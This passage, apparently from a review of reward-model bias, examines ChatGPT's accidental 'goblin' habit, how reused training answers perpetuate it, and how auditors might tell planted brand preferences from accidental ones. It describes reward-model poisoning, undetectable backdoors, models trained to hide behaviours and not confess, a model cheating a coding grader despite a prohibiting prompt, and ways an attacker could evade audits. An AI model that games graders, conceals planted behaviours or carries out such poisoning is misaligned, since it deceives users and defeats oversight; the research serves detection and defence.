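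Reward models can also give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model relative to the others. The correlation with the reward models' scores averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. A similar preference may explain why Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean SHP model gave high scores to PaLM 2's answers. Such a preference would give a systematic advantage to answers that sound like a particular company's model. This differs from promoting a named thing, which happened by accident with creature words in ChatGPT.

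## Goblins in ChatGPT: an entity promoted by accident

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward meant to encourage its Nerdy personality, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Each personality that users could choose had its own system prompt, and the Nerdy one called for a playful, wise mentor who uses language to undercut pretension. In reinforcement learning, one reward signal favoured answers that fitted this personality, but it also tended to favour answers with creatures in their metaphors. The policy therefore learned to mention goblins, although nobody had picked them as a target entity.

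The habit first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

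GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger increase in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* mentions users who complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported this on 28 April, according to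 Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The post gives no formula, but for a reward signal $k$, the comparison amounts to something like

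$$u_k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(\bar r_{k,t}^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_{k,t}^{\,\text{without}}\Big),$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks with at least one answer of each kind and $\bar r$ is an average score. Comparing answers within a task prevents a misleading result if, say, storytelling tasks attract both goblins and high scores.

The Nerdy reward stood out immediately in the audit. It gave answers with creature words higher average scores in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half for a reward with no preference. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, which also affects how much of the preference a policy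 learns.

The comparison also doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Deleting the goblin and scoring the answer again would distinguish between the two explanations, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs isolated the effect of padding. The policy could learn to mention goblins in either case, because a high score reinforces the whole answer.

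The method also requires someone to suspect a word first, since it compares answers with and without that word. The developer has to record each reward signal separately, or the comparison will show a preference but not which signal caused it. Answers without the word would also be scarce for a policy like the most extreme ones in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, which named Coca Cola in practically every answer.

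It is also unclear where the reward came from. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a 2026 forum post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander guessing that a couple of raters "must have been really into it". OpenAI's post mentions no raters. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on preference pairs, or from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. The case is therefore evidence of how a policy picks up a skew from its reward, but not of how preference pairs introduce that skew.

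### How the habit spread to other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. During training, OpenAI tracked mentions in answers with and without that prompt, and they grew by nearly the same proportion in both.

Suppose the log-odds that an answer mentions a goblin are $a$, plus $b$ if the Nerdy prompt is present. Rewarding goblins in Nerdy answers raises $a$ and $b$ equally, because both affect those answers. If each rises by 1, the log-odds rise by 2 with the prompt and by 1 without it, so the odds grow 7.4-fold and 2.7-fold, respectively. For a rare word, the odds are almost the same as the frequency. If goblin mentions grew by the same factor with and without the prompt, nearly all of the change would therefore be in $a$, which applies in both cases.

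The same relative growth can still lead to very different rates. A tenfold increase could take mentions from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

Figures for the finished models show much less spread. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality, and the table shows these changes converted to multiples.

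| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

If mentions had grown in the same proportion everywhere, they would also have risen roughly 40-fold in the default personality. On a log scale, the default's rise was only about 13% as large as Nerdy's. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results. Its training curves may cover only one stage, and later training may have reduced the habit. The drop for Efficient and Professional suggests that a sober system prompt can also suppress it.

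Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each copy of a model with one system prompt, on answers that always included the word "goblin", and then tested it with other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers with that prompt and in an average of 50.5% with others. The figures for Qwen were 56.0% and 39.4%.

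The habit spread much less from a persona called Playful Mentor, appearing 61.9 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under the others. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, a habit generally spread less when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was further from its representation of no system prompt. The average correlations were 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

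This need not contradict OpenAI's account, even though Nerdy was also a playful mentor, because a gap measured in percentage points can hide a large relative increase outside the training prompt. The model's earlier training matters too. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model about goblins with no system prompt and then trained sycophancy with a persona prompt, the gap for sycophancy shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A model that has already been through several rounds of training may therefore spread a new habit more widely than a fresh model would.

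Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment with GRPO, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding tasks with a grader it could cheat. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers with the training prompt, and in 53.6% with a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

As a remedy, they also tested penalizing changes in how the model answers without a system prompt. In the goblin experiment, the penalty reduced Llama's mentions with other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% and left the habit intact with the training prompt. In the coding experiment, it nearly eliminated cheating with every prompt they tried and kept most of the accuracy gain. A developer could use this penalty without knowing which word to look for, but it would not help if the starting model already had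 the habit.

### How reused answers keep a habit going

OpenAI describes a loop that could carry the goblins from one model to the next:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those contain goblins.
2. The policy learns from its scores and mentions goblins in more of its sampled answers.
3. Developers reuse some of the sampled answers as supervised fine-tuning data.
4. The newly fine-tuned model mentions goblins more often before reinforcement learning begins, so there are more goblins to reward.

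ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins can persist after the reward for it ends, because answers that mention them are in the training data. Best-of-N training also trains a policy on its own selected answers, but the reward model selects each new batch.

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers and reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by 7.4. The rate would rise to about 0.7%, and every later model that started from clean data would end there too. But if each new model first learned to copy the previous one's answers exactly, the second would end at 5% and the third at 29%. Growth would be slower in practice because real fine-tuning data include many other answers. Even so, removing the reward before the fourth model would not bring the rate back to 0.1%. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model would not help either, because that model would already mention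 goblins more often.

The evidence for the loop is suggestive. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but it doesn't say how many there were or how many came from answers written with the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI identified the reward, so the reward may also have affected that model directly. OpenAI reports no training runs with only the reward or only the reused answers, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The post also came out too early to show whether models trained on the filtered data lost the habit.

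The loop needs a few goblins to start, and these seem to have come from earlier models. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blogger, found goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT conversations going back to GPT-4o. OpenAI also says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### If the word had been a brand

Goblins are easy to notice. Mother Jones quotes an answer that includes the phrase "because ovens are filthy little goblins", which most readers will find strange. If a reward had favoured a brand of oven cleaner instead, the answer would have looked like ordinary advice. The investigation began with complaints and a researcher who remembered an odd word, and a plausible product recommendation might not have prompted either.

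Promotion of a brand could also be harder to notice if ChatGPT already mentioned the brand often. Suppose ChatGPT mentioned goblins in 1 of every 10,000 answers before the reward took effect and in 2.75 afterwards, a rise of 175%. For a brand that already appeared in 100 of every 10,000 answers, the same number of extra mentions would be a rise of 1.75%, which a change in what people were asking about could easily explain.

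Some creature words pose a milder form of this problem. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the tic, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* points out that even "gremlin" has an ordinary technical use, since engineers often use it for hidden faults in a machine. Someone has to read the answers to tell legitimate uses from the tic. With a brand, that person would also have to judge whether the product deserved the recommendation.

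The same-task comparison would still work for a brand if someone thought to check it, but the result would be harder to interpret. A reward might give higher scores to answers about running shoes that name Brooks because specific advice is more useful than vague advice. A better test would compare answers that name Brooks with otherwise similar ones that name a competitor.

OpenAI could filter creature words out of the training data and lose little, but removing every answer that names a popular product would also remove good recommendations. A system prompt that allows a brand only when it is relevant would do little to limit its promotion, because the brand is relevant in most answers where a vendor would want it.

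### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published no data, and it reported increases without giving the base rates. Its figures for the Nerdy personality still allow a rough upper limit. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses and two-thirds of goblin mentions. If each response with a goblin was counted once, and every Nerdy response had one, then 3.75% of all responses mentioned a goblin, as did about 1.3% of those outside the Nerdy setting. These are the highest possible rates, and the true ones were presumably much lower. They are averages over ChatGPT, so some users could still have seen goblins constantly.

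The closest thing to an independent measurement comes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* preserves Arena's statement that a plot of its own traffic confirmed that the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" changed across GPT models. Arena said it used no instruction against creature words, so the Codex restriction could not have affected its results. The surviving statement includes no numbers, and press reports such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat OpenAI's figures.

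The forum post also describes a small test of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten answers per model for each question. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The post presents these results as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback caused the habit.

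The test was too small to show that. If a model mentioned goblins in 1.3% of its answers, a set of ten answers would contain no goblins about 88% of the time. The questions also didn't call for the playful explanations in which OpenAI found the habit. One person who replied had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and then told it they liked a goblin reference. After that, goblins and tiny hats appeared every other turn.

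## Whether an audit can tell a planted preference from an accidental one

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward it had designed itself, so it had no reason to suspect sabotage. If the word had been a brand name, OpenAI would also have wanted to know whether someone had planted the preference. An audit can show what a reward model favours, and sometimes which data caused the preference, but establishing a motive is much harder.

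### Why scores cannot reveal intent

In the toy model, 1,000 pairs that favour a brand give the brand the same weight whether an attacker injected them or annotators sincerely liked it. The two reward models are the same function, so every test of their scores gives the same result for both. The two datasets could also be identical word for word, in which case reading the pairs would not reveal which set an attacker had injected.

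In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about image classifiers. They conclude that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about what clean data look like. When they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels alone, the trained classifier tended to label any picture with an added hat as a cat. Classifiers trained on the original ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, similarly tend to label a picture "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it, although nobody tampered with the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in cleanly trained classifiers.

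This argument shows that scores can't prove intent if an accident could have produced them. They can still make planting more or less likely, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid \text{scores})}{P(\text{accident} \mid \text{scores})} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})} \times \frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{planted})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{accident})}.$$

Suppose that only about one in a thousand unexplained preferences is planted, and that an auditor finds that one of them shows a pattern 50 times as common among planted preferences as among accidental ones. The odds that it was planted rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, which would justify investigating further but not accusing anyone.

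### Which patterns point to planting

An auditor can infer almost nothing about intent from a preference for longer answers, because so many clean reward models have one. The reward model that Wang and colleagues poisoned scored the longer answer higher in only 50.2% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' unpoisoned models preferred padded answers 60% of the time, so an auditor looking for a length attack might well suspect them instead of the poisoned model.

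A preference for one company over its equivalents is stronger evidence of planting, since few accidents would single out one soft drink. But swapping the names can make a planted preference look like a general one. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, a model poisoned to favour Coca Cola also favoured praise of Pepsi. Accidental preferences can also be specific. Nobody planted the preference for goblins, and DPO moved OLMo 3 towards particular brands even though the DPO data contained almost no brand comparisons.

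A preference confined to one data source is also suspicious, but sources that nobody has poisoned often differ too. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An auditor would have stronger evidence of poisoning if two sources with similar prompts, answers and annotators differed in their preference for a single brand.

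Khaddaj and colleagues' defence assumes that the planted feature is the strongest in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. In the clean toy dataset, one more win raises the brand's weight by 0.049 and length's weight by 0.00005. Any rare feature therefore looks strong by that standard, even if nobody planted it.

### Auditing what the policy does

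In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours that include flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by fine-tuning the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

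The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
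| A helper model that sets up prompts for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In an earlier auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues had introduced the technique of asking a model to write the user's next message. Tools that read or changed the model's internal representations did worse than the three that used helper models. These internal tools improved results for some models trained on documents, but barely helped with those trained on demonstrations.

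The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone, because they appeared in the models' ordinary answers. Self-promotion is the behaviour most like promoting a planted brand, so this is encouraging for developers worried about a brand that turns up everywhere. But the agent worked on the premise that each model had a planted behaviour, and every model in the benchmark did, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report one in a model that has none.

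Audit success also depended on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Giving the model raw text to continue worked more than 80% of the time for models trained on documents. For models trained on demonstrations, the gains from the helper models were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. A policy that learns a habit from a reward model has not been trained on a description of it, so it may be more like the models trained on demonstrations, which were harder to audit, but AuditBench includes no model trained with a reward model in this way.

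Narrow preferences are even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in a model. Audits of the model's behaviour found nothing unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, but inspecting the training data worked better.

A developer who still has the policy from before training can compare the two versions without first guessing a word. Christian and colleagues score each possible one-word answer by

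$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities in the two models. A word that rises from 1% to 10% scores about 0.13. One that rises a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, scores almost zero, which keeps words that neither model would ever write off the top of the list. As a test, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and this score recovered them better than the alternatives they tried. The method depends on asking a question that the brand could answer, and it shows what changed but not who wanted it to change.

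### Editing answers and scoring them again

An auditor can test whether the reward model itself favours a brand by comparing its scores on counterfactual pairs that differ only in the brand. The policy's behaviour alone can't establish this, because the policy may have learned to favour the brand from fine-tuning data that the reward model never saw.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for features to test. A language model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and suggests what the higher-scoring one did better. A second step adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He, Wu and colleagues then use DPO to train the language model to prefer suggestions that pass.

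On one of the three reward models, 21% of an earlier method's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 48% of the best trained explainer's. Across all three, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38% to 48%. So most explanations that sounded plausible to a language model failed at least one test, even when they came from a trained explainer. A developer who asks a chatbot why a reward model scored an answer highly should treat the reply as a guess to be tested.

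An auditor can also score the same pairs with other reward models to see whether they share the preference. Hahm and colleagues wrote answers to 1,000 prompts in two versions, one with the word "AI" and one without. Their own reward model gave the versions with the word an average of 5.84 points and the others 5.23. Four outside reward models tended to score the versions without it higher. The preference for "AI" was therefore peculiar to their model, whereas many clean reward models favor longer answers.

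This case also shows that an audit could look for tampering in the wrong place. The attacker had tampered with the policy that wrote the answers, but GPT-4.1 had labelled the pairs soundly, so checking the labels for dishonesty would have found nothing.

### Describing in words what a dataset rewards

A counterfactual test needs a candidate feature. Two recent tools search for candidates in the preference pairs, so a developer can run the tools before training a reward model.

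Movva and colleagues' tool converts the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recurring components, finds 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in words, based on some examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. The table gives some of the results.

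| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| Reddit (SHP) | Jokes instead of giving advice | +3 points | 11% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

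The features captured about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over chance in predicting which answer won. They also led Movva and colleagues to correct the data by reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the most pronounced preference against refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Performance on other tasks held up.

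The large penalty on sustainability in one dataset seems to be accidental. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that responses scored badly because they mentioned sustainability when it had little to do with the question. An attack on environmentalism would produce a similar penalty, so someone expecting sabotage would think they had found it. A brand could also get a bad score by accident if models kept mentioning it where it didn't belong.

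This tool probably would not find a planted brand. The rarest feature among the published examples occurs in 4% of pairs, while Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 4.6% of HH-RLHF and only 1% of SHP. The tool also has only 32 features to describe everything, so it could easily miss the attack on SHP. Nobody seems to have run it on poisoned data.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, can look for preferences in smaller parts of a dataset. They take features from inside the language model and group the pairs by what both answers are about, ignoring which one won. For each group of pairs $B$ and each group of related features $R$, they compute

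$$\Delta = \text{average of } u_R \text{ inside } B \;-\; \text{average of } u_R \text{ outside } B,$$

where $u_R$ measures how much more often those features appear in a pair's chosen answer than in its rejected one. A large $\Delta$ means that the labels favour the features in that part of the data more than elsewhere. They keep only differences that point the same way in both halves of the data.

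The researchers tested the tool on Dolci, the public data used to train OLMo 3, by comparing its predictions with how Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. A second version, which groups pairs by prompt, explained 58%. The tool also predicted that Dolci would weaken the model's refusals, because some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall.

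Pairs about soft drinks would probably fall into one group, where a preference for Coca Cola could stand out even if it was not noticeable in the whole dataset. This is also untested. Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of their data, in one case with answers that mentioned goblins, but they used those runs to test ways of removing a trait they already knew about.

### Tracing the pairs to their source

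Once a developer knows what the reward model favours, they can look for the pairs responsible. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a chosen behaviour. The researchers flipped labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to favour length or sycophancy, then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Influence functions found the flipped labels better than every other method the researchers tried. This is more promising than discarding the pairs with the highest loss, which did little against RankPoison. But an honest annotator who likes long answers would produce labels with the same influence.

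The developer needs records to trace preference pairs to the people who supplied them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) covers models that many participants train together by sending in updates. The server saves the model and each participant's updates at intervals, then uses these records to work out who caused a suspicious mistake in the finished model. For preference data, the developer would store who wrote each answer, who labelled the pair and when it arrived. Nobody can do this for SHP after the fact, because its labels come from Reddit's vote totals.

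If each label carries an annotator's ID, a developer can check whether a preference is widespread. The Community Alignment dataset includes these IDs, and Movva and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each annotator. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The same analysis could show whether a preference for a brand comes from most annotators or a handful.

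In the toy model, if one contributor supplied all 1,000 pairs, removing that contributor's data returns the brand's weight to zero. If 200 contributors supplied five pairs each, removing any one contributor's data hardly changes the weight. Neither result shows whether the preference was planted, because a single contributor may simply love the product, and 200 accounts may belong to one person.

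The developer can test for causes other than the data by retraining on the same pairs with trusted software and new random numbers. If the preference disappears, either the original software or chance caused it. Checking that the original run followed the prescribed algorithm would not rule out tampering, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers. That kind of backdoor needs a secret key to activate, though, so it would not explain a brand that appears in everyday answers.

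An auditor can also train on the same pairs but start from a different language model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models based on Llama and Gemma differ even when their preference data are identical, so if a preference for a brand disappears with the new model, it may have come from pretraining. But the pairs could still be poisoned, because in PoisonBench the same poisoned data made one model name the entities in most triggered answers and had practically no effect on another.

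### Does intent matter?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether an unwanted preference was planted or accidental, because users get the same bad advice either way and the developer should remove it in both cases. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) take this approach to image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They look for methods that repair a model after its developer has found some of the bad data, without assuming what kind of manipulation took place. In one of their two tests, they swap labels between two classes, which they note could come from an attacker or from annotators who misread their instructions.

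Their results show that it is hard to repair a model by deleting bad data. Deleting 80% of the manipulated images and retraining from scratch did not remove the damage, even though manipulated images made up only 1% of the training set. One method removed a planted trigger when only 10% of the manipulated images had been identified, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely on the swapped labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when developers find less than 80% of the bad data.

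The toy model suggests that a planted brand preference would be just as hard to remove. Deleting 800 of the 1,000 injected pairs lowers the brand's weight only from 3.9 to 2.4, and deleting 990 leaves it at 0.4, because so few clean pairs mention the brand. A developer could instead add 1,000 pairs in which an equally good answer without the brand wins, which brings the weight to zero without identifying any poisoned pairs. Bhalla and colleagues' methods don't require finding the bad pairs either. One of them subtracts a measure of the unwanted trait from the reward, and it substantially reduced the traits they had planted, regardless of what would have caused those traits in practice.

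In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that in some settings a developer can remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect. Their methods require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody knows of such a structure for good advice about soft drinks.

The opposing view is that an attacker will adapt and return. Khaddaj and colleagues note that some defences look for poisoned examples that stand out in a model's internal representations, and that attackers who know this can design examples that blend in. Someone promoting a soft drink could spread their pairs over many accounts, or promote a few rival drinks as well so that swapping the names reveals little. The same person may also have contributed pairs that promote other products or train behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Correcting only the preference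 an audit found would leave these other effects in place.

Some of this disagreement is about causes rather than motives. Accidental preferences can recur too, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. A developer who corrects the scores without looking for the source may see the preference again in the next model, whether or not anyone planted it. Intent matters for deciding how far to extend the search and whether to trust the source again.

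The first view implies that a developer who finds an unexplained preference for a brand should act at once, without waiting for an explanation. They would swap in a competitor's name to check whether the preference is for the brand or just for specific advice. If it is for the brand, they would add balancing pairs, retrain, and check the new policy's outputs, since Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one bias can strengthen another.

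On the second view, the developer would copy the original data and reward model before changing anything, because the repair destroys evidence. The developer would then trace the most influential pairs to their contributors and examine everything else those contributors supplied, including fine-tuning data. If one source accounts for most of the effect, the developer can stop using it until someone has reviewed it. This loses little data if the source is small, and the developer doesn't have to accuse an annotator who may just have liked the drink.
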